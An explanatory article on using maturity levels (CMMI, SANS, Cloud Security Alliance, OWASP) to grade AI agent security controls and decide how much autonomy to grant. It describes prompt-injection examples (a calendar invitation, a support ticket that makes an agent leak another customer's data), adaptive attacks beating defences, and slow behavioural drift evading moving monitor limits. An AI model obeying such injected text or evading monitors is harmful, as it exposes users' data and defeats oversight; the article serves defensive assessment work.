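# Maturity levels for AI security controls and how they limit the autonomy an organisation should deploy

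## What maturity levels measure

A maturity model is a scale for grading how reliably an organisation does a particular kind of work. Most such models have five levels. At the lowest level, the work depends on whoever is doing it, and at the highest, the organisation measures the work and keeps improving it. The best-known scale began in the 1980s as a way for the US government to judge its software contractors, and since 2025 several bodies have adapted it to the security of AI systems. Some of these bodies also use the grade to decide how much an organisation should let an AI system do on its own.

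That decision often concerns a small change. For example, a company has an AI assistant that finds a free slot in several people's calendars, drafts an invitation and waits for an employee to approve it, and the company wants to remove the approval step. It first has to judge whether its AI security controls are ready. These are the technical and organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit harm when an attacker manipulates the system or the system exceeds its permissions. The company can fairly easily check that it has a list of what the assistant may access, a log of what it did and a way to switch it off. It is much harder to know whether staff will still be updating the list next year, or reading the log when they are busy, and a single check before launch can't show that. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six cybersecurity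 agencies from five countries tell organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance", and to consider whether something less risky would handle a repetitive task just as well.

### Agents, agency and autonomy

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records. The calendar assistant is an agent because it can send an invitation, unlike a chatbot that only writes replies. *Interagency AI Agent Guidance*, the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the six agencies' document, lists editing files and filling in forms among the things agents do.

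The cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes agency from autonomy in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Agency is the range of actions a system is permitted and able to take. An assistant that can create calendar entries has more agency than one that can only read them. Autonomy is how far the system decides and acts without human approval. The same assistant has low autonomy if an employee must approve every invitation, and high autonomy if it books meetings without approval. AWS pairs agency with controls on permissions and boundaries, and autonomy with oversight and behavioural controls.

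Removing the approval step raises the assistant's autonomy but doesn't change its agency, because the assistant can take only the same actions as before. The employee who might have noticed a strange invitation no longer reviews those actions, so another control has to detect it.

Deployment scope is the agency and autonomy an organisation grants a deployed AI system, the data the system can read and how far its actions reach. For example, a scheduling assistant might be allowed to create meetings without approval for the twelve people in the sales team, and to read their calendars but not their email.

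Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, an attacker might send the sales team a calendar invitation whose description tells the team's AI assistant to copy everyone's appointments to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction when it reads the description while looking for a free slot.

### From a quality grid to CMMI

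The idea that organisations mature in stages predates its use in software. In the 1979 book *Quality Is Free*, Philip Crosby described five stages of quality management in a company, from "uncertainty" to "certainty". Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted these stages to software. Humphrey took the adapted version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. The federal government had asked the institute for a method of assessing software contractors. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out five levels and reported preliminary tests on about 35 projects in ten organisations.

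The institute also issued a questionnaire, and Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) complained that people too often treated it as the model itself. Their report, *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, gives the full account of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), combined several models that organisations had been using side by side. The CMMI Institute, which the professional association ISACA acquired in 2016, now maintains CMMI and offers a version for organisations adopting AI.

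Paulk and colleagues expected mature organisations to do better on cost, schedule, functionality and quality, and they wrote the detailed practices with large government contracts in mind. They did not account for an attacker who adapts to the defences. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026), organisations can now select security as a domain, but the underlying maturity levels are still the ones Humphrey built for software projects.

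### The levels, and two meanings of "managed"

The plain-language descriptions below follow the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*, with some detail from the older editions.

| Level | Name in the 1993 CMM | Name in CMMI today | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Incomplete | The work may or may not get done, and nobody can say which. |
| 1 | Initial | Initial | Work gets done, but unpredictably. People react to problems, and success depends on individuals. |
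| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Each project plans, performs, measures and controls its work. Projects may do this differently. |
| 3 | Defined | Defined | The organisation has standard ways of working, and projects adapt them. People prepare for problems in advance. |
| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | The organisation sets numerical targets and uses statistics to control and predict results. |
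| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | The organisation uses what it measures to keep improving, and copes well with change. |

A regular review of what an agent may access illustrates the levels. At level 1, an engineer does the review when she remembers. At level 2, her team has a schedule, a named owner and a record of each review. At level 3, every team follows the same company procedure. At level 4, the company knows how long unneeded permissions usually last and notices when that changes. At level 5, it uses those figures to change how it grants permissions.

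The word "managed" refers to different levels in different maturity models. In Humphrey's 1987 levels and the 1993 CMM, it means level 4, where an organisation controls its work with detailed measurements. In CMMI, it means level 2, where each project has basic planning and control. A supplier who describes its AI controls as "managed" could therefore mean either. Current usage follows CMMI, so the word on its own normally means level 2, but asking the supplier for the level number and the model would confirm which it means. Some editions of CMMI also include a maturity level 0, but *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, from 2010, does not.

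All these levels grade a process. Paulk and colleagues distinguish between the results an organisation can expect from a process and the results it actually gets, and they predict that the gap narrows as maturity rises. Whether this holds for security incidents has to be tested. They also count effectiveness as part of maturity, which gives some protection against rating a company highly for running a useless control consistently. That protection looks weak, though, because the assessment teams they describe work from questionnaires, interviews and documents. Such a team can establish that a company maintains its prompt-injection filter on schedule, but somebody has to attack the filter to find out whether it stops prompt injection.

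The highest levels were also initially based on less evidence than the lowest. In 1993 there were only a few examples of organisations at levels 4 and 5, and Paulk and colleagues say they defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries.

### A control that exists and a control that lasts

For someone deciding about an agent, the most useful idea in these models is institutionalisation. A control exists if someone performs it, but an organisation has institutionalised it when it has become part of how people work and has enough support to survive staff changes and crises. Paulk and colleagues describe building an infrastructure and a culture so that practices "endure after those who originally defined them have gone".

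Their report breaks this down into five features that assessors can look for. One is the activity itself. The other four are what make the activity last, and for the access review they might look like this:

- **Commitment:** a policy requires the review, and a senior manager backs it.
- **Ability:** the reviewers have the time, the training and the access they need.
- **Measurement:** someone tracks how many reviews happen and what they find.
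- **Verification:** someone outside the team checks that the reviews follow the procedure.

A company can have the activity and none of the rest. Its access review then works well only as long as one conscientious engineer stays. Paulk and colleagues describe the same thing in level 1 organisations, where a forceful manager can resist the pressure to take shortcuts, but the stability ends when that manager leaves.

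Humphrey proposed a simple test of an organisation's maturity, based on what it does in a crisis. An organisation at the Initial level may have formal procedures, but it has no mechanism to make sure people use them, and people drop them under pressure. Humphrey thought that a process appropriate to the work must be used even in a crisis, and that an inappropriate one should not be used at all. For the calendar agent, what happened to the access reviews during the last outage or rushed launch is probably better evidence of maturity than the written policy.

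Later editions express the same idea in different words. The CMMI Institute's *A Word from Our CMMI Chief Architect* uses "persistent and habitual", a description that excludes any process people ignore, abandon under pressure or let slide over time. Even organisations that go through appraisals (formal assessments by trained assessors) find this difficult. ISACA's *How CMMI Creates Habit Persistence* (2022) reports a survey by the appraiser Brian Gallagher, with 325 responses from 20 organisations under appraisal. The average score was 83.6 per cent. The weaker areas included using metrics, holding people accountable, providing resources and checking that people follow the process, which are more or less the four supports above. Respondents were describing their own employers, so if anything I expect actual practice to be worse.

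Humphrey warned that organisations at level 2 rely on their experience of similar work, often without realising it, and that a new technology can make this experience irrelevant and may even do more harm than good. An organisation that earned its level 2 on conventional software has shown that it can repeat familiar work, but agents that choose their own actions may be too different for the grade to carry over. It seems safer to assess the controls on the agents themselves.

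### One practice or the whole organisation

CMMI has two kinds of grade, which are easy to confuse, and neither measures how capable an AI model is. A capability level applies to a single practice area, which is a group of related practices such as configuration management (keeping track of versions and changes). A maturity level applies to the organisation across a predefined set of practice areas. Capability levels run only from 0 to 3 (Incomplete, Initial, Managed and Defined).

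Under version 1.3, an organisation reached maturity level 2 only by meeting the goals of all seven practice areas in the set, among them project planning, configuration management and the management of supplier agreements. If it fell short in one area, it remained at level 1. The levels don't measure anything outside the set, so a company could hold maturity level 3 and have no process for testing agents against prompt injection, provided that no area in its set called for one.

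For a decision about a particular agent, a list of capability levels is usually more informative than one maturity level. In the format version 1.3 provides, the organisation writes a target profile, naming the areas that matter and the level it wants in each, and compares it with an achievement profile of the levels it has reached. If the calendar agent needs level 2 in both access control and incident response, and the company has level 3 in the first and level 1 in the second, the comparison shows that incident response falls short. However, two organisations can compare profiles only if they chose the same areas, which helps to explain why customers still ask for a single number.

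Anyone relying on a maturity rating should also check which part of the organisation was assessed. Paulk and colleagues note that "the organisation" in an assessment may be a company, a division or one site, and that the choice of projects to examine can change the findings. A supplier's level 3 rating for its consulting division is weak evidence about the team that runs its AI agents.

### Order without distance

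The five levels form what Paulk and colleagues call an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Level 4 is above level 2, but it is not twice as mature, and the model does not imply that it is twice as safe.

Each maturity level supports the next. If an organisation collects level 4 statistics before its teams share a standard process, the figures tend to mean different things in different teams. Organisations do adopt practices from higher levels early, but Paulk and colleagues warn that a process without its foundation fails under stress, when people need it most. Paulk and colleagues also estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 can take several years, and that each later step usually takes about two.

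Averaging maturity levels is unreliable because they are ordinal. The numbers show only the order of the levels, so any other rising sequence would do as well. Suppose company A has level 1 in access control and level 4 in logging, and company B has level 2 in both. A's average is 2.5 and B's is 2, so A looks better. If the levels 1 to 5 are relabelled 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, A averages 4 and B averages 5, so B looks better, although neither company has changed anything. A requirement such as "at least level 2 in access control", which B meets and A does not, avoids the problem because it uses only the order and gives the same result whatever the labels.

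## How initial and managed AI security controls differ

A requirement such as "at least level 2 in access control" is only useful if an assessor can tell level 2 from level 1. For a single practice area, the CMMI Institute describes level 1 as "not a complete set of practices" and level 2 as a "simple, but complete set". The distinction depends on completeness, not sophistication. A spreadsheet of AI agents can reach level 2 if it lists all of them and someone checks it against the real systems every week. An expensive discovery tool stays at level 1 if the company runs agents in three cloud accounts but has connected the tool to only one.

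### Three tests for level 2

CMMI doesn't specify how to judge whether an AI control is complete, but three questions are mostly enough. Does the control work when its author is away? Does it work under pressure? Does it work in every deployment the company wants it to cover? The first two follow from Paulk and colleagues' description of immature organisations, and the third follows from CMMI's wording.

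An assessor can test whether a control depends on the person who set it up by asking when that person last took two weeks' leave, then checking the records from those weeks. If access reviews stopped during the leave and resumed afterwards, the control depends on that person. To show that someone else can run the control, the organisation needs a review that a deputy carried out, not just a deputy's name in the policy.

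The assessor can check whether the control works under pressure by finding the dates of the last outage or late launch in the incident records and looking at how the control operated on those days. Interviews are weaker evidence for this because people tend to describe the written procedure rather than what they did.

Checking a control's coverage requires a list of deployments from a source other than the control's owner. Suppose the sales team reviews the permissions of four agents, but the company's identity system shows five agent accounts in that team. The review is at level 1, even if the team reviewed those four carefully. A company can pass this test by defining the control's scope narrowly, so the scope should always appear next to the grade.

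A control that fails any one of these tests is at level 1. This applies even if a team has eleven of its twelve agents under control, because an attacker can choose the twelfth. A single lapse does not put a control at level 1 if the team noticed it and caught up, because level 2 includes monitoring the work and the correction shows that someone was monitoring it.

Passing all three doesn't show that a control is at level 3. To establish that, the assessor compares teams and checks whether they work from the same company standard, adapted where necessary. CMMI's capability levels for a single practice area stop at level 3, so the meaning of a "level 4" control comes from the maturity levels for whole organisations. In the 1993 CMM, Paulk and colleagues describe a level 4 process as one that runs within measurable limits, where people act when a result falls outside them.

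### Seven controls at four levels

Two organisations have assigned some of these controls to maturity levels. The *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sets control objectives, which are outcomes an assessor can check. The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes what scores from 0 to 5 look like for fifteen questions. The questions are based on the model in Cochran's *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (2026).

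In the table below, cells that name a source use the maturity level that source assigns. The other cells are illustrations written to fit CMMI's definitions of the levels.

| Control | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Evidence that settles the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory and ownership | An engineer keeps a partial list. | Cloud Security Alliance: someone reconciles three sources by hand. | Cochran: every agent has a documented human owner. | SANS Institute: metrics track the inventory's coverage and drift. | Agents that the assessor finds elsewhere and then looks up in the list |
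| Agent identity and credentials | Some agents borrow an employee's login. | Each of the team's agents has its own credentials, and the team replaces them on schedule. | SANS Institute: every agent has a distinct identity with limited access. | SANS Institute: credentials rotate and expire through a formal, automated process. | Account settings, and the dates of the last few replacements |
| Tool permissions | The agent inherits a broad role, and its prompt tells it what to avoid. | The team lists the permitted tools, enforces the list outside the model and reviews it. | All teams use one approval process and adapt it to their agents. | The company tracks unused permissions and acts when they pass a limit. | A forbidden action that the assessor attempts with the agent's credentials |
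| Defence against prompt injection | The team has switched on a filter for one source of text. | Every source of outside text has a defence, an owner and regular tests. | Teams share a design standard and a set of test attacks. | SANS Institute: detection runs in real time. | New attacks aimed at the defence in use |
| Action logging | Logs cover some actions, and nobody reads them regularly. | Logs cover every action, the agent can't alter them, and a named person reads them. | SANS Institute: structured logs link each step and tool call. | SANS Institute: records also trace the reasoning behind decisions. | One real action, traced back to the person who authorised it |
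| Stop mechanism | There is a button that nobody has tested. | The team drills a written procedure for one agent. | Every agent follows a company-wide stop standard. | The company measures stopping times, and a time outside the limits triggers action. | An unannounced drill that the author doesn't run |
| Adversarial testing with incident response | The team tests once before launch and improvises when something goes wrong. | The team tests on schedule and after changes, follows a written response plan and closes its findings. | SANS Institute: incident procedures are specific to AI. | SANS Institute: a dedicated team attacks the systems, and staff track detection and response times. | One finding, followed from test to fix to retest |

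### Why the published numbers do not line up

The Cloud Security Alliance sets no objectives for level 1 because it defines a level 1 company as one with no AI-specific capabilities, which leaves nothing to measure. CMMI's level 1 is higher, since people at that level do some of the work. A level 1 result from an assessment based on the Alliance's model could therefore describe a company with a partial inventory or one with none, and anyone relying on the result should ask which it is.

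The Alliance gives "manual reconciliation across three sources" as a general example of a sign of level 2. The example fits best under inventory, where an analyst might compare the register of approved agents with the accounts in the identity system and the charges on the cloud bill. This comparison can reveal an agent that appears on the bill but not in the register. The Alliance regards manual reconciliation as a useful step towards higher levels but does not include it in its catalogue of recommended controls. Its main weakness is probably that it depends on the analyst being available, because often only one person knows how to match the three lists.

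A SANS Institute score of 2 is not evidence of CMMI level 2. At that score, SANS describes an inventory of approved tools with "known gaps" and separate credentials for only some agents. Both controls are incomplete, so they belong at level 1 on CMMI's wording. SANS also tells respondents to score themselves no higher than 2 for anything they can't back with a document, policy or metric, so a 2 may instead mean a complete control that nobody has documented.

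Several SANS descriptions of a 4 are about automation or tracking. A company that records its average response time meets the description, but CMMI's level 4 also requires it to work out which response times are normal for it. The word "managed" adds to the confusion, because Cochran uses it in the name of stage 4.

Maturity models place named ownership at different stages. Cochran requires a documented human owner for every deployed agent from stage 3. Okta, an identity software company, puts a central registry that ties each agent to a human owner in the first of its four stages. In *Governing AI Agent Identities*, Borah (2026) introduces owners at stage 3 of five, but also wants every agent to have one before it goes into production. Borah works for Akto, which, like Okta, sells products for securing agents.

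These disagreements are more about where each ladder starts than about whether agents need owners, but they mean that a level number has to be read alongside the model it comes from. The placements are also early expert judgements. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the Alliance received over 600 comments on the structure of its model, but had not yet put the individual control objectives through public review when it released them in May 2026.

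### What an assessor looks for

An inventory is the control an organisation can most easily overestimate, because a tidy list looks complete even when systems are missing. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, requires an inventory of deployed AI systems that names the platforms, the models with their versions, the owner, the risk category and the service providers. Its assessors look for a policy and a procedure, test a sample to see whether the organisation follows them, and then look for measurements. HITRUST also uses "managed" in yet another sense, as the name of a last category that covers whether the organisation has a process for dealing with the problems it finds.

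An assessor can find unregistered agents by starting from the identity system or the cloud bill and checking each agent against the inventory. Starting from the inventory and checking that each agent exists can find only agents that have since disappeared. HITRUST requires a review of the inventory at least every six months, although its example tests mention only an annual one. Both intervals seem long for agents that an employee can set up in an afternoon.

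Assessors need to check what a credential can access as well as how the company stores it. Borah describes a support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket and puts another customer's details in its reply. It could do this because its access token dated from a two-week pilot and covered the whole customer table. Moving the token into a secrets manager, a secure store for passwords and keys, would protect it from theft but would not narrow the agent's access. An assessor who checks only for the secrets manager could easily grade this control too high.

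Credential rotation is simpler to check. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the security non-profit OWASP, includes the requirement "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". A schedule in the settings is a start, but dated records of several rotations, including one while the usual engineer was away, are much better evidence. AISVS levels, from 1 to 3, describe how much security assurance a system needs, so meeting AISVS level 2 does not mean that a system has reached maturity level 2. Borah adds that a credential should expire in less time than the company would typically take to notice its misuse. If detection takes three days, a stolen key that lasts a year will probably keep working until the misuse is noticed.

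For tool permissions, what matters most is where the limit is enforced. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends enforcing limits in the infrastructure outside the agent, because prompt injection can override instructions to the model. Suppose the calendar agent's prompt tells it never to delete meetings. The assessor can bypass the model, take the agent's credentials and ask the calendar system to delete a test meeting. If the meeting is deleted, the limit exists only in the prompt, and the team has an incomplete control. Borah places the enforcement of least privilege (giving each agent only the access its purpose requires) at stage 4, which is stricter than the table's level 2. The table uses the lower level because a single team can restrict its own agents without statistics.

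A defence against prompt injection has to cover every place where outside text reaches the model. For the calendar agent, that includes invitation titles, descriptions, attachments and perhaps attendees' names. A team that filters only descriptions is at level 1. It can reach level 2 by covering the rest, testing regularly and making someone responsible for the results. The grade reflects only how well the defence is maintained, so the assessor should report alongside it how often test attacks succeed.

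The system has to record what the agent did, and somebody has to read the record. Companies more often neglect the reading. AWS compares an agent that can change its own logs to an employee who can edit the audit trail. To test the logging, the assessor can pick an invitation that the agent sent a month ago and ask the person on call to find out who authorised it and what the agent had read beforehand. If only the engineer who built the logging can answer, the control fails the absence test. Evidence that somebody reads the logs is harder to find, but a few dated queries about odd entries are a good sign.

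Adversarial testing belongs with incident response because one test can exercise both. For example, the company can send the calendar agent a harmless invitation with a hidden instruction, without warning the staff on call, and see whether the agent follows the instruction, whether anybody notices and what they do next. For the SANS Institute, a score of 2 means that AI systems are included in ordinary security tests but not tested deeply, and that the general incident process has no steps specific to AI. Such a process may well lack instructions for withdrawing an agent's access or finding the text that misled it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, free from the influence of the people who manage the AI systems.

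### The stop mechanism from level 1 to level 4

None of the fifteen SANS questions covers how quickly a company can stop an agent, so the four levels here are illustrative. The closest published examples are about revoking credentials. Borah puts real-time revocation at stage 4 of 5, and Okta puts rapid revocation of a compromised agent's sessions at its highest level.

At level 1, the sales team's calendar agent has a "disable" button that an engineer added before launch and nobody has pressed since. The control catalogue entry *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, from myctrl.tools, requires that "mechanisms exist" for authorised people to halt an agent immediately, and an assessor who reads this literally might accept the button. But the button may only prevent new tasks. Twenty invitations could still be queued, and the calendar system would still accept the agent's credentials.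 The problem is worse if the agent has passed work to other agents. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, whose example is an agent that has already handed out access keys and started parallel tasks.

At level 2, the team has a written procedure for this agent and practises it. The procedure might have six steps:

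1. The person on call prevents the agent from starting new tasks.
2. They revoke its credentials and any keys it has passed to other agents.
3. They cancel queued invitations and stop any agents working on its behalf.
4. They check the calendar system's own log to confirm that no more actions are arriving.
5. They save the agent's logs and memory for the investigation.
6. They tell the sales team to book meetings by hand until further notice.

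The last step is easy to forget, but people hesitate to stop an agent if they have no other way to do the work. The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft guidance for financial institutions includes both kill switches and continuity plans for when a model is unavailable, according to Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*.

A drill can apply all three tests at once if a deputy runs it on a busy day, without help from the engineer who wrote the procedure, and then checks every route by which the agent can act. A failed drill doesn't rule out level 2 if the team fixed the problem and repeated the drill successfully. The record of that repair is probably more convincing than a single perfect result. Borah points out that a company that has never run a revocation doesn't know how long it takes.

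At level 3, the whole company has one standard for stopping agents. It defines "stopped", for example as the point when none of the agent's credentials work and none of its actions reach another system. Every team has to pass a drill before launch, and anyone on the company's on-call rota can stop any agent. Teams still adapt the details. The finance team's payment agent, for instance, may need a step for half-complete transfers that the calendar agent doesn't need. The standard also has to cover agents the company buys, where the supplier may control part of the shutdown. To check this, the assessor picks an agent from a team that didn't help write the standard and asks someone from another team to stop it.

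At level 4, the company measures how long stopping takes and knows what is normal. Suppose twelve monthly drills of the calendar agent took between 33 and 47 seconds, with a mean of 40 seconds and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) of about 4. A common way to set an upper limit is to add three standard deviations to the mean:

40 + (3 × 4) = 52 seconds

The next drill takes 75 seconds. This is above the 52-second limit, so the company must investigate under its rule. It finds that an update to the identity system lets old credentials work for longer. The team corrects the setting and repeats the drill. Without the limit, someone might have dismissed the slow result as bad luck. Twelve drills is a small sample, and stopping times often have a long tail of slow results, so the company should treat the limit as provisional.

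The company needs a second limit, based on the harm it can accept. If the agent can send 30 invitations a minute, a stop that takes 40 seconds lets through up to 20. If the company can accept only 10, it needs to stop the agent within 20 seconds, so its present process is too slow, even though it is stable. It could speed up the procedure or cap the agent's actions. LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists such caps, called execution budgets, among the standard's requirements for agents, along with circuit breakers that interrupt agents automatically.

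A drill usually starts when someone decides to stop the agent, but an incident starts earlier. Borah recommends measuring from when a credential is compromised to when it becomes useless. By that measure, a company that takes three days to notice an attack and 40 seconds to end it has a stopping time of three days. Both figures are useful, as long as nobody reports the 40 seconds as the full stopping time.

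### Why level 4 is hard for AI

Stopping times depend mostly on the company's own staff and systems. Level 4 becomes much harder when a company wants to put limits on the model's behaviour, such as the share of hidden instructions that an agent follows. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a search for the moment when behaviour changes. The company calculates a statistic W from everything it has observed up to time t, and raises an alarm the first time that W exceeds a threshold b:

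alarm time = the first t at which W(t) > b

The company chooses b so that false alarms are rare while the system behaves normally. It therefore needs a stable picture of normal behaviour, which is hard to get for AI systems.

A model can give different results for the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 agent tasks under the same conditions. Across models, the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 per cent (GPT-Sol) to 46 per cent (Sonnet). In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 24 but every time on only 12. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Security tests of agents face the same problem, although the percentages don't carry over directly because these tasks didn't test security controls.

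Statisticians developed control limits to deal with random variation, so it doesn't rule out statistical control, but it does mean that the company has to run more tests. If an agent follows 2 per cent of hidden instructions, independently each time, the chance that 50 test attacks all fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a clean result would not be surprising. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the company needs about 300 attacks with no successes.

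A more serious difficulty is that the amount of variation can change from one set of runs to the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet's results varied on 25.3 per cent of the 87 tasks in one set of runs. In a separate set, which used the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46 per cent. At the first set's rate, a random selection of 50 tasks would have included about 13 with varying results, but the second set had 23. A company that had set its limits from the first set might have mistaken the second for a change in the agent.

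Attackers also adapt, unlike the faults in a manufacturing process. Many tests of prompt injection use a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), several defences that let through few fixed attacks failed in up to 50 per cent of cases against attacks that the researchers revised after each attempt. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable.

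*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, provides similar evidence. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time, so any defence tested on that model would have looked excellent. New attacks restored a meaningful success rate against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed one. A company could therefore chart its results on a fixed test for a year and see every point within the limits, without knowing that attackers had found a way through. Refreshing the attacks helps, but it also changes the test, so the company can no longer compare this month's figure directly with last month's.

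The supplier can change the model as well. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that provide AI models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine companies offer dated or otherwise versioned names, which help a customer stay on one version, but only five document a name that fixes the exact version. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. Even when the model stays the same, a supplier may change the filters or hidden instructions around it.

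Such a change is often hard to tell from ordinary variation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of database code passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 on one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure. They may be right, but the model's output varies, so one failure could also be chance, and their trial was small and manual. To tell the difference, a company would need many runs of the same test from before and after the suspected change.

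If normal behaviour keeps shifting, the company could let its limits shift too. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* by simulating five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. When they fixed the limits using an early period, the agents' legitimate learning set off repeated alarms. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the false alarms mostly stopped. They then made one agent turn hostile, eventually giving a planted reply 75 per cent of the time. The moving limits caught the change when it took 10 steps, but largely missed it when it took 800, because the limits drifted along with the agent. The slow attack also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

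Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow attacker can always evade such moving limits, up to a ceiling that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow attacks. A fixed rule outside the model avoids this trade-off, but only for the actions it covers. For example, a block on invitations to outside addresses doesn't depend on any estimate of normal behaviour.

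Monitoring can work well when an agent's behaviour changes a lot. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the researchers had deliberately altered and none of the ten they had left alone. The altered agents were between 3.3 and 8.3 times over the threshold, so none was a borderline case. A different method of setting the threshold would have triggered a mild warning for three of the unaltered agents.

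For most companies, level 4 is therefore a more realistic aim for their own operations than for a model's behaviour. They can set meaningful limits on stopping times, the age of credentials or the number of unregistered agents. Limits on behaviour need a new baseline whenever the model changes, and AWS recommends automated tests after each model update for much the same reason. With ten releases in nineteen months, monthly measurements would give a company about two results per version, far too few to set a limit, while daily automated tests would give it nearly sixty. A supplier that reports level 4 for its defence against prompt injection should be able to state which model version its current limits are based on, how many tests it ran on that version and when it last changed the attacks.

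## Choosing a maturity model and calculating a score

A company can get quite different grades for the same controls depending on which maturity model it uses. The four most likely candidates are all recent. OWASP released its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) in August 2025. The SANS Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance each published an AI security maturity model in May 2026, and the CMMI Institute launched CMMI AIM, a version of CMMI for AI, a month later. Two other models grade AI adoption more broadly. One is from MITRE, and *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes the other.

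### What each model grades

The Alliance's model grades a company's whole security programme. The Cloud Security Alliance says plainly that the model doesn't answer whether a particular AI project is secure, and it offers a separate catalogue of controls and a questionnaire for that. The model has twelve categories in three domains:

- Foundational: governance, organisation management, identity and access management, and security monitoring.
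- Structural: infrastructure, models, applications and data.
- Procedural: risk and provider assessment, AI-supported development and the software supply chain, privacy and compliance, and incident response.

A company could reach level 3 in most of these categories and still have a calendar agent with too much access, perhaps because the sales team ignored sound company rules for agents. The Alliance accepts that many of its control objectives can be used to check a single deployment, and that is probably the best use of the model for a decision about one agent. Each objective is labelled with the kinds of deployment it applies to: models the company runs itself, models it uses through a cloud provider's managed service, and models or AI features it buys directly from a provider. A company that subscribes to a calendar agent can skip the objectives meant only for firms that run their own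 models.

The SANS model has three pillars. Protect covers the security of AI systems, Govern covers policy, risk and oversight, and Utilize covers how well the security team uses AI in its own work, for example to detect attacks. The Alliance deliberately leaves out what Utilize covers. A good Utilize score is weak evidence that a calendar agent is safe to run.

Utilize also makes the total score a partly circular basis for granting autonomy. In SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), the fifteen-question self-assessment, a company scores 4 for automated response when its AI responds autonomously in validated scenarios, and 5 when AI agents have the authority to fix simple problems themselves. A company can therefore raise its total by giving its security agents more autonomy, then cite that total as a reason to give the calendar agent more autonomy.

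AIMA covers a good deal besides security. The security company Tripwire lists its eight domains as responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. OWASP adapted AIMA from its Software Assurance Maturity Model, which grades how organisations develop software. It therefore seems to suit companies that build AI systems better than companies that buy them, although OWASP intends it for both. A good overall result could come from careful work on fairness, which does little to stop a malicious calendar invitation. For an agent, the results for design, implementation, verification and operations matter more than the total. (AIMA is separate from OWASP's newer framework for agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* covers.)

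CMMI AIM grades how an organisation manages its work when AI is part of it. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), all 31 of CMMI's practice areas now contain some AI material, and 126 of the 276 individual practices have AI additions. The other 150 have none, so an organisation with good general processes already has much of what an appraiser looks for.

ISACA lists Data, Security, and at least one of Development and Services as the required domains for an AIM appraisal. People, Safety, Suppliers and Virtual (remote collaboration) are optional. A company that bought its calendar agent might care most about how it manages AI suppliers, but its AIM level could leave out much of that. AIM distinguishes three usage scenarios by how independently the AI works, but the level describes the organisation rather than any one agent.

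### How the level names line up

CMMI AIM uses CMMI's established appraisal methods, so the table below uses CMMI's level names for it. AIMA has only three levels above zero, so the table places them according to Tripwire's descriptions rather than by level number.

| Level | SANS | Cloud Security Alliance | CMMI AIM | Nearest level in OWASP AIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a possible score, but not a stage) | (no such level) | Incomplete | 0: no appreciable activity |
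| 1 | Unaware / Ad Hoc | Initial | Initial | 1: ad hoc awareness |
| 2 | Reactive / Policy-Emerging | Repeatable | Managed | |
| 3 | Defined / Risk-Informed | Defined | Defined | 2 (a rough placement) |
| 4 | Managed / Integrated | Capable | Quantitatively Managed | |
| 5 | Optimizing / Adaptive | Efficient | Optimizing | 3: fully integrated and continuously optimised |

Level 3 is the top of the AIMA scale, though it is easy to mistake a supplier's level 3 for the middle. The same number can also mean different levels of maturity in different models, so a company at SANS stage 2 may be only at CMMI level 1.

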